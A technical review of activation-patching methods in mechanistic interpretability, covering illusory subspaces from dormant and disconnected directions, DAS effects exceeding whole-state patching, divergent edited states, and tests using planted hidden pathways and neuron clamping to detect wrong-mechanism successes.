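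The probability example describes a model that was almost undecided, but GPT-2 starts at odds of about 33 to 1 here, so removing 46.7% of the logit difference is a substantial change. Counting changed answers can also miss real contributions when several components share a signal. When Wu and colleagues reran the task, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. They also got 0% for each individual attention head in layer 8, including the two that earlier research had identified as carrying the signal. Even so, a researcher who had judged the MLP direction by accuracy would have rejected it and avoided the mistake.

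In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that one pair. The result is therefore poor evidence that DAS would mislead someone who trained on many examples and tested on new ones. It does show that an MLP layer can contain a direction that changes a fact when copying the whole layer doesn't, which is enough to support the link to fact editing. The criticism doesn't apply to the indirect object experiment, which tested on new names and a new template.

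### The choice of basis

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy network are artificial, because the labels depend on describing the hidden state by its three units. Other sets of perpendicular directions describe the same network equally well. In the table, the first number is how much the hidden state changes along a direction when x rises by 1, and the second is how much the output changes per unit of movement along that direction.

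| Direction | Change per unit of x | Effect on the output | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Disconnected |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | Dormant |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Carries x |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22 | 0 | Disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Carries x |

The last three rows also describe the network completely. In that description, the supposedly misleading direction carries the input to the output, since 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The network's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. Wu and colleagues make a related point by writing the function as x − x + x, which copies the input in two equally valid ways.

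Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer, a similar change of description would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components such as attention heads and MLP layers meaningful, because different components often do different jobs. Someone who rejects those boundaries has much less reason to call the MLP direction misleading.

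The MLP result could also be explained by two real signals about name position that cancel on every ordinary input. The direction (u + r)/√2 has a partner, (u − r)/√2. Patching along the first moves the activation by δ/2 along the dormant direction, and patching along the second moves it by −δ/2, so patching along only one direction disrupts the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, since the effect also appears with random weights and strong signals seldom cancel almost exactly. If every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair, all of those layers would also have to take part in the task. Research on self-repair shows that components often oppose each other, but the cancellation measured there was usually partial.

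### What the dispute leaves open

Both groups accept the algebra, expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, and conclude from their experiments that the layer 8 MLP contributes little or nothing to the name position signal. They disagree about whether a large disconnected part counts against an explanation, whether to judge a patch by the logit difference it removes or the answers it changes, and whether the result should be called an "illusion". Copying the whole state measures how much of the effect the network itself produces at that site, but, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, it doesn't settle whether "illusion" is the right word.

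The patch confirms that moving the activation along this direction can change which name the model gives. But it gives false support to the claim that the model uses this direction to track name order, because transferring everything the layer computes about name order doesn't produce the effect. Calling the direction latent structure doesn't change this.

### Which tests of feature descriptions are exposed

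Nobody appears to have measured how often this artifact affects tests of feature descriptions, so the following risks are inferences from the mechanism.

Directions optimized for their effect are the most prone to this problem. Gradient descent will include a disconnected part whenever that raises the score. Testing on new prompts doesn't rule this out, because a direction with such a part can work on those prompts too. Directions computed from the activations alone, such as the difference between the averages of two groups, are not optimized for their effect.

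A direction in the hidden activations of an MLP layer is at risk even if nobody trained it for its effect. In GPT-2 small, a random direction in these activations has about 87% of its length in the null space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on them has to reconstruct all their variation, including variation that does not affect later layers. A feature's encoder could therefore detect a property from disconnected variation while the feature's decoder direction has a dormant part. Copying the feature's activation from another prompt would then change the output through the dormant part, much like a patch along v. An SAE trained on the layer's output or on the residual stream avoids this particular null space.

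Picking features because they steer well also selects for large effects, though less strongly than gradient descent does, because it can choose only from the directions in the dictionary. Steering adds a fixed amount instead of copying a difference, so a dormant direction can work without a disconnected part. Requiring that the feature also activate on the right texts doesn't remove the risk, because the encoder can meet that requirement while the decoder direction produces the steering effect.

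Suppose a researcher tests 16,000 features in an MLP layer and keeps the one that best makes the model write about bridges. The feature also activates on texts about bridges, so both results seem to support calling it a bridge feature. She then copies the layer's whole activation from a text about bridges into the model's run on a matched text about tunnels, and the model becomes no more likely to write about bridges. The layer may still represent bridges, but she has no evidence that this information affects the output on these texts.

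Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. Searching there reduces the risk but does not remove it. A direction in the residual stream may still combine a part that varies but does not affect the relevant components with a part that affects them but rarely varies. Also, a single token position is not a bottleneck for information that later layers can get from other positions.

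### The decomposition test

The test of Makelov and colleagues for a direction v in an MLP layer's hidden activations separates what the patch copies from what the layer can pass on. The steps below include the test and additional checks based on their other experiments.

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in the property and played no part in finding v. Patch along v and record the change in the logit difference and the share of changed answers.
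2. Compute the null space of the down-projection W. Split v into its projection onto that space, v_n, and the remainder, v_r, and note the length of each.
3. Patch along v_n alone. The output must stay the same apart from rounding, and any larger change means that there is a bug.
4. Rescale v_r to length one and patch along it alone.
5. Copy the whole MLP activation from the source.
6. Compare how well v_n and v_r separate the two groups of prompts in unpatched runs. If only v_n separates them, v_r is dormant with respect to this property.
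7. Measure the layer's output before and after the patch along v. A strong dependence on the property that appears only afterwards is further evidence of a path that ordinary inputs leave unused.

Steps 4 and 5 carry most of the weight, and it helps to read them together.

| Connected part alone | Whole MLP activation | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps most of the effect | About the same effect as v | No sign of a dormant path |
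| Loses most of the effect | Little or no effect | The patch works through a dormant path |
| Loses most of the effect | About the same effect as v | The layer carries the property, but perhaps along another direction |
| Keeps most of the effect | Little or no effect | Something else in the layer offsets this direction in ordinary runs |

There is no agreed threshold for "most". In GPT-2, the rejected MLP direction kept 29% of its effect and the accepted residual stream direction kept 91%, so those cases were easy to tell apart. A result near 60% would be much harder to interpret. Repeating the search in an MLP with random weights shows how large an effect the method can find when the layer has learned nothing about the property.

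In the toy network, the layer's output affects the answer along only one direction. If the researcher defined the null space by that direction instead of by W, the rescaled connected part would be the same for every v, and the test could not tell one v from another. Leaving out the rescaling would make a good direction look bad whenever much of its length is in the disconnected part. Reporting the lengths of both parts, and the result with and without rescaling, shows whether the conclusion depends on rescaling.

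For a subspace with several dimensions, the researcher splits each direction and patches all the parts together, as in the experiment with 100 dimensions. In the residual stream, she also has to decide which later components to count as reading the direction. Makelov and colleagues could use three name movers because earlier research had identified them. If they had included every later attention head, the null space would have been empty and every direction would have passed.

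## When a patched part has a larger effect than the whole state

Makelov and colleagues accept a residual stream direction in GPT-2. Patching along it changed the answer more than copying the whole state did, even though the whole state includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this often happens with learned directions, and worked out when it can happen.

CausalGym is a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts published in 2024 to compare ways of choosing which part of a state to patch. It has 29 linguistic tasks, such as changing a subject from singular to plural and checking whether the model's next verb changes too. At each of the benchmark's nine model sizes, a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. In another 2024 study, Curt Tigges and colleagues learned a direction in Pythia-1.4B for a text's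 sentiment. Patching that direction at every position of a layer scored 109.8%, on a scale where copying the layer's whole state scores 100%.

The sentiment result could be noise. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, which includes 100%. The CausalGym result is more robust, although they found an error in the benchmark's code. It swapped the token positions of the two sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored higher than the whole state at every model size. After they corrected the code and retrained DAS on the affected tasks at five model sizes, its median score was still 1.9 to 3.7 times that of the whole state.

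CausalGym's control gives little support to the common assumption among researchers that a larger effect is a sign that a direction isolates a property more cleanly. The control subtracts each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels. After that subtraction, DAS did no better than the whole state on the median task at seven of the nine model sizes.

### Why the effects of the parts add up

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient of the logit difference, here the source prompt's answer minus the base prompt's answer, with respect to the state. If the output responds linearly, adding a vector v to the base state changes the logit difference by w · v. Copying the whole state adds Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one adds only (d · Δ)d, and its effect is

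$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

Now take a complete set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The dot product of two vectors equals the sum of the products of their coordinates in any such set, so

$$\sum_j e(d_j) = w\cdot\Delta$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative total effect, pushing the answer back towards the base.

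Suppose w and Δ both have length one and are 60 degrees apart. The table shows the effect of patching along four directions in the plane that contains them.

| Direction d | d · Δ | w · d | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the state change Δ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Along the gradient w | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between Δ and w | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

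The whole state has an effect of cos 60° = 0.5. The halfway direction has an effect of 0.75, the largest possible for any single direction, and the remainder has an effect of −0.25.

A patched part can have a larger effect than the whole state even if no component of the model opposes the patch. The patch along the halfway direction moves the state by 0.75 along Δ and by 0.43 at a right angle to it. The source and base states don't differ in that second direction, but the output is sensitive to it, and the movement in that direction produces half of the patch's effect. The remainder moves the state back by the same 0.43, so the two sideways movements cancel when the whole state is copied.

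For an angle θ below 90 degrees, the largest effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state, is

$$\frac{e_{\max}}{w\cdot\Delta} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This ratio is 1 when the state changes along the gradient, 1.5 when the change is 60 degrees from the gradient, and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. In the dormant-path case, where the angle is 90 degrees, the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

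These formulas describe one pair of prompts, but DAS has to find one direction for many pairs. If all pairs share the same gradient direction, the result carries over to their average. If they don't, a single direction may have a smaller average effect than the whole state. Suppose that in one pair the state changes by one unit along a first direction, and the output responds only to that direction. In a second pair, the same is true of a perpendicular direction. Patching the whole state then has an average effect of 1, while patching any single direction has an average effect of at most 0.5. On the IOI task with twenty names, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the best single direction they found had a smaller effect than the whole state in every model. With 16 dimensions, DAS had a larger effect than the whole state on this task too.

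### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, so the loss keeps falling as that answer becomes more likely. In the example with 60 degrees, a direction with an effect of 0.75 therefore has a lower loss than one with an effect of 0.5, even though patching the whole state produces an effect of only 0.5. Gradient descent will turn the direction towards the halfway point. A loss that penalises the squared distance from 0.5 is instead lowest at an effect of 0.5.

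To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with different objectives and kept everything else the same. They used 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, which gave 1,168 usable model-task pairs. For each pair, they trained a single direction at the readout, the residual stream at the last token after the last layer. The prompt can affect the answer only through this state, so copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as giving the model the source prompt. They call this effect T.

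With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With a squared error aimed at T, starting from the same directions, the median gap between the effect and T was 3%. A third objective, which matches the source run's probabilities for all next tokens, gave a median effect between 0.91 and 1.06 times T.

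A loss aimed at T should end near T, so that result alone is weak evidence. The theory also made predictions that could have failed. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average state change was about 80 degrees. This angle, measured on the training prompts, predicted the largest effect of any single direction on the test prompts with a median error of 2% to 6%, depending on the model. This result excludes Gemma 2 9B because its capped logits make the linear approximation less accurate.

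The 28 exceptions, in which some direction exceeded T but cross-entropy did not clearly do so, are also consistent with this explanation. In 27 of them, the base prompt's answer typically had a probability below 1%. Lowering that probability further would increase the logit difference but hardly raise the probability of the desired answer, so it would barely reduce the cross-entropy loss.

Another possible explanation is that the prompts differ in a second property, which pushes the answer back toward the original when the whole state is copied. Paired agreement prompts in CausalGym often differ in the noun itself as well as its number. With new pairs that differed only in number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.

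The excess persists on new prompts when the sideways shift works the same way on every prompt. On a set of factual tasks, DAS exceeded T on held-out prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, mostly because no single direction clearly exceeded T on them.

### Inside the network

A single token position in a middle layer usually passes on only part of the difference between two prompts, so the right reference there is the effect of copying the whole state at that site, not T. This effect occasionally exceeds T, because a mixture of base and source states may move the output further than the source prompt does. In Pythia-410M, copying the states of the adjective and the verb in a sentiment task restored about 120% of T at two layers.

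Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in six models of up to about a billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T. A site may matter only together with another part of the sentence, so they also measured what each site adds when they copy it along with one other region of the same layer. They took the larger of the two values as the reference, and DAS still exceeded it at 15,998 sites.

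At 4,300 sites, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect by either measure, but patching the learned direction did. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but about one in ten was above 0.43 T. Someone who tested only the learned direction would wrongly conclude that the model uses these sites for the task.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to sum up the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" as "great" or "terrible". The source prompt has a negative adjective and verb instead. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of about 0.1 T, while patching in only the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 T. When the researchers froze all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 T. A learned direction can include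 whatever makes a later head attend to the verb, even if the two prompts don't differ in that respect. Patching it in can then increase attention to the verb where copying the whole state would not. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the whole-state effect.

The training objective also made a difference inside the network. The learned effect was usually larger than the site's whole-state effect when the target of the squared error was T, but close to it when the target was the whole-state effect. Patching along a direction can produce more than the whole-state effect even without training. Summed over the sites outside the IOI task, patching along the average state change gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but patching along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

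### When the map can fit any algorithm

DAS searches only for linear subspaces. Some researchers want to remove that restriction because a model may encode a property in a more complicated way. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a framework for mechanistic interpretability that allows this. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same results as matching interventions on the algorithm's variables. An alignment map connects the network to the algorithm. The researcher applies the map to the hidden state, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, and applies the inverse map to get an edited state. In DAS the map is a rotation, but the definition permits any invertible map.

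Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition then becomes empty. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
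- The algorithm's steps can be assigned to the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions help explain why this works. If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table, sending each edited state to one that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

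Experiments went further than the proof, because they succeeded on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as the map. Their algorithm for the indirect object identification (IOI) task had one variable, the order of the names. They reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, where accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

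The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map works on new inputs. The paper's learned maps worked on held-out prompts with names from training, but accuracy was low on new names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful control for a flexible map, though it would not remove the excess effect of a linear direction.

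Linear directions may still be meaningful despite this result. A rotation can't contain a lookup table of this kind, and in Pythia-410M the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model solved the task, and CausalGym shows that a single linear direction can produce an inflated effect. A search restricted to linear maps can also miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly, so a failed search is weak evidence that the property is absent. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

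### Reporting the whole-state effect beside the learned one

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check for any learned effect. The check requires at most five patched runs per test pair at each site and no gradients.

1. Copy the whole state at the same site, on the same prompt pairs, and report the effect with an interval. At a single position, also measure what the site adds when one other region of the layer is copied, and use the larger value as the reference. Choose that other region on the training pairs. At the readout, or when patching every position of a layer, the reference is T.
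2. Report the learned effect divided by the reference. If the interval for this ratio lies above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

The check in every case is to repeat the learned patch with later attention patterns frozen. The table shows the results for the film review, with effects as multiples of T.

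| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned, attention frozen | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | Below the whole |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 | About equal |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 | Above, mostly through attention |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | Above, not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | No evidence that the model uses the site |

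If patching a learned direction has a smaller effect than patching the whole state, the direction may still carry part of what the site passes on. The smaller effect isn't evidence against the direction, because the site may carry the property along several directions or act jointly with another position.

If patching the learned direction has about the same effect as patching the whole state, the size of the effect is no reason to suspect the direction, but it doesn't confirm it either. In the 60-degree example, patching along the state change and patching along the gradient both give exactly the whole-state effect, though only the first follows how the state differs between the prompts. The misleading direction in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues also gives the whole-state effect, so the decomposition test is still necessary.

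When patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the direction can move the answer further than the site does in ordinary runs. The direction may still partly capture the property, as the residual stream direction in GPT-2 does. But the extra effect isn't evidence that it isolates the property better than a direction with a smaller effect.

The effect of patching the whole state can be a misleading reference if the prompts differ in more than one way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature raises the logit difference by 1.0 and a second difference between the prompts lowers it by 0.4. Patching the whole state then has an effect of 0.6, while patching along the correct direction for the feature has an effect of 1.0. Using prompts that differ only in the property under test avoids mistaking this larger effect for a sign of an incorrect direction.

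Accuracy can fail to show that a patched direction has a larger effect than the whole state. If patching the whole state already produces the desired answer on every pair, no direction can score higher, whatever its effect on the logits. This happened in 317 of the 1,103 readout cases in which DAS exceeded T, so the check should use the logit difference.

The check compares two measured effects and doesn't depend on the linear approximation, which is much more accurate at the readout than inside the network. At 4,894 of the sites inside the network, DAS exceeded the largest effect that the approximation allows, mostly through attention. The reference copies at most two regions of a layer, at the last token of each, so it can miss an effect that needs three regions together. The study is a new preprint. A proof checker has verified its first-order mathematics, but the measurements still need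 independent replication, particularly inside models above a billion parameters, where the study covers only three tasks.

The effects of patching individual SAE features need not add up to the effect of patching the whole state, because the features' decoder directions overlap. Whole-state patching can still serve as a reference when a researcher copies a feature's activation from another prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering or ablation, so their results don't show how often those edits produce effects that the model itself would not produce.

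## Checking whether the model computes normally after the edit

Even if a patch's effect is no larger than the effect of patching the whole state, the patch could still produce the answer through computation that the model never performs on real text. To check for this, the researcher has to look at what happens inside the network after the edit.

### Edited states that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs produce. Copying one coordinate between two natural states can be enough. Suppose the natural states for one answer fill a disc of radius r. Measured from its centre, the source state is (r, 0) and the base state is (0, r), both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (r,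 r), at a distance from the centre of

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

The patched state is 41% further out than any natural state. Each of its two coordinates has an ordinary value, but the two values never occur together naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with sides parallel to the patched directions. Copying one value at a time is therefore safe only if every combination of ordinary values is also ordinary, which is unlikely for related features.

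They also measured divergence in real models using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. They tested mean-difference patching (which adds the difference between the average states of two groups) and SAE reconstruction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a variant of DAS on a 7B model. For all three methods, the resulting states were further from natural states than a second sample of natural states was. The SAE test replaced activations with unedited reconstructions, so it doesn't measure how much divergence clamping a feature adds.

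Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under mild assumptions that a steered state, produced by adding a vector to the model's activations, has zero probability of exactly matching a state that any prompt produces. Prompts form a countable set, so the states they produce are scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a vector almost never lands on one. Even if someone chooses the vector to match another prompt's state at one token, the match fails at the next token. But the proof doesn't show whether an edit has changed how the model computes its answer, because a steered state could be a millionth of a unit from a natural one and still count as unreachable.

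### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues consider divergence harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later computation. If ψ represents the later layers, adding a vector v is harmless in this sense when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x. A new combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose one feature is 2 when a related feature is low and 5 when it is high, and later layers use only the first feature's sign. Copying the 2 into a state where the related feature is high creates an unnatural pair, but the output is the same because the sign hasn't changed.

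Divergence is pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway and so undermines a claim about the model's own mechanism. Grant and colleagues give a small network in which a mean-difference patch does this. Its state has four numbers, and it answers A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. Each unit outputs zero when its formula is negative:

- Unit 1 is 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5.
- Unit 2 is h₂ − 0.5.
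- Unit 3 is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄.

Each answer has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the patch adds this vector to each B state.

| Run | State | Units 1, 2 and 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first input | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
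| B, second input | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Patching with the same vector changes the answer to A on both B inputs. On the first, the patch works entirely through unit 3, which is zero on all four natural inputs. On the second, it works through a unit that the network ordinarily uses, and the hidden units take exactly the values they have on the first A input, even though no natural input produces the patched state.

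Moving the edited state back to the nearest average of natural A states is an obvious remedy, but it can cause a false refutation. Grant and colleagues note that it removes the effect on the first input, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. The same step moves both patched states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero, so it also removes the effect that worked through unit 1. That state is the midpoint between two natural A states, and the network does not recognise it as A.

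An edit can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They add a third answer, C, to the network. C becomes more likely as unit 3 or a separate context signal rises. With a context signal of 0.9, the first A input still gives A, but the first patched B input gives C. With a signal below 0.75, both give A, so an experimenter who tested only weak contexts would miss the difference.

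Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. In the slides for their conference talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. The first patched B input supports only the claim about *a* pathway. Divergence that doesn't change the later layers' output can also mislead someone with a narrower question. If a later layer computes h₁ − h₂, adding 1 to both numbers leaves its output unchanged, but a measurement of what h₁ alone contributes would be wrong by 1.

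### Training patches to stay near natural states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose gives DAS a second training goal. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which the subject is plural and the tense is past. The researcher collects natural inputs with both properties and averages their states to get a target h*. For an edited state ĥ, the extra loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)$$

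This loss is lowest when the edited state matches the target in position and direction. The researcher multiplies it by a chosen weight and adds the result to the usual DAS loss.

On a price-tagging task in the 7B model, small weights reduced the divergence while the patches produced the intended answer as often as before. The other tests used artificial data with ten classes on a two-by-five grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Along the directions that matter for the answer, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 after training on the output alone and 0.007 after training only on a version of the new loss restricted to those directions. Accuracy was above 99% with both. Directions learned with the new loss also worked better on a separate group of classes.

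Across 30 training runs, those with more divergence had lower accuracy on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. The runs also differed in their training loss, so this correlation doesn't show that divergence itself lowered the accuracy.

The method requires natural inputs with the right combination of properties. These were rare in the price-tagging dataset, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a new text for every patch. They also caution that the loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

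Other remedies also target the edited state. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) presents a diffusion model, trained on activations, that can move steered states back towards natural ones. The curved paths that Wurgaft and colleagues use for weekdays and ages have a similar aim. All of these remedies would be more convincing if closeness to natural states at the edited site reliably meant that the model then computes its answer normally.

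### Planting a wrong mechanism

Nobody can test that directly in an ordinary model, because nobody knows which successful interventions used the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this problem by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

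A planted unit reads the input x of a later MLP layer at the last token and computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u\cdot x - b)$$

Here u is a direction of length one, and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts, and the model's answers to them don't change. It switches on only when an intervention pushes the later layer's input further along u than any benchmark prompt does. Each experiment with pathways used 24 planted units. For half of them, the layer's input varies a lot along u, so an edit could activate them by overshooting. For the other half, the input hardly varies along u.

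Liu and Chen connected the planted units to the output in four ways.

| Pathway type | Where the planted signal goes | What becomes unnatural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | New units write directly to the output | Units that are normally zero become active |
| Hijack | Extra input to one existing neuron | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| Distributed | Extra input to 64 existing neurons | Individual neurons leave their ranges |
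| In-range | Extra input to 128 existing neurons, each kept within its range | Only the combination of values |

The silent, hijack and distributed types are visible in single units, and the in-range type isn't.

To label an intervention, they compare the logit difference with the pathways on and off. An intervention is pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the margin for the model's answer. It is a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only while the pathways are on. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in favour of the intended answer. If turning the pathways off lowers it to 1, the pathways supplied 3 of the 4, so the intervention is pathway-dominated, but it still produces the intended answer without them. If the difference falls to −1 instead, the intervention is also a wrong-mechanism success.

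The main experiments covered about 1.4 million interventions. These included whole-state patches, mean-difference patches at various strengths and several versions of DAS.

### Distance at the edited site

The usual way to look for unnatural edits is to measure how far the edited state is from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest natural state and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural states. They evaluated each measure by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a random genuine success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

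On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway type, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Researchers can't simply reverse the rule and distrust small edits, because the two distances scored between 0.47 and 0.62 on the verb task in the Pythia models.

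The same distances look much more useful when failed interventions are included. They then scored 0.53 to 0.84 at finding pathway-dominated interventions, because larger edits are more likely to activate something unusual. This advantage disappears among successful interventions, which are the ones researchers usually interpret.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) already relies on distance. It fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much each direction varies, is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. Both thresholds are doubtful. A natural point in a 768-dimensional normal distribution typically has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless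 the distance is rescaled. A correct patch should also have a large effect, so the second threshold can't separate genuine successes from false ones. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 in Liu and Chen's experiments.

Grant and colleagues suggested a further test. It takes the part of the edited state that lies off the local surface, adds it to other natural states and checks whether the output changes. The test's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, so it sometimes did very well and sometimes far worse than guessing.

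### Clamping the later units

Liu and Chen propose checking the later layers instead. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the edited run while clamping every neuron to its range, so that a value above the range drops to its upper limit and a value below it rises to its lower limit. The score, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), is

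$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

LD is the logit difference after the edit. If LD is 5 without clamping and −1 with clamping, and the typical natural margin is 4, the score is (5 − (−1))/4 = 1.5. In this case, the edited answer depended on activity outside the natural ranges.

The small network above shows why this can work where correcting the edited state fails. Unit 3 is always zero on natural A inputs, so clamping sets it to zero and removes the whole effect of the first patch. The second patch leaves every unit within its range for A, so clamping changes nothing.

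The table shows how well the distance and clamping methods identified wrong-mechanism successes. Each number is an average over experiments, and ranges are given where a result covers several pathway types.

| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, all types | Clamping, visible types | Clamping, in-range type | Projection and clamping, in-range type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
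| GPT-2, verb | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verb | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verb | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

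Clamping scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the visible types, partly because clamping the planted units in silent pathways to their natural value of zero is almost the same operation as switching them off to get the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible types as a check that the method works at all. The hijack and distributed results are more informative because their planted signal passes through neurons that are also active on natural prompts. A stricter version that clamps only neurons that are almost always inactive scored 0.51 to 0.77 on these two types.

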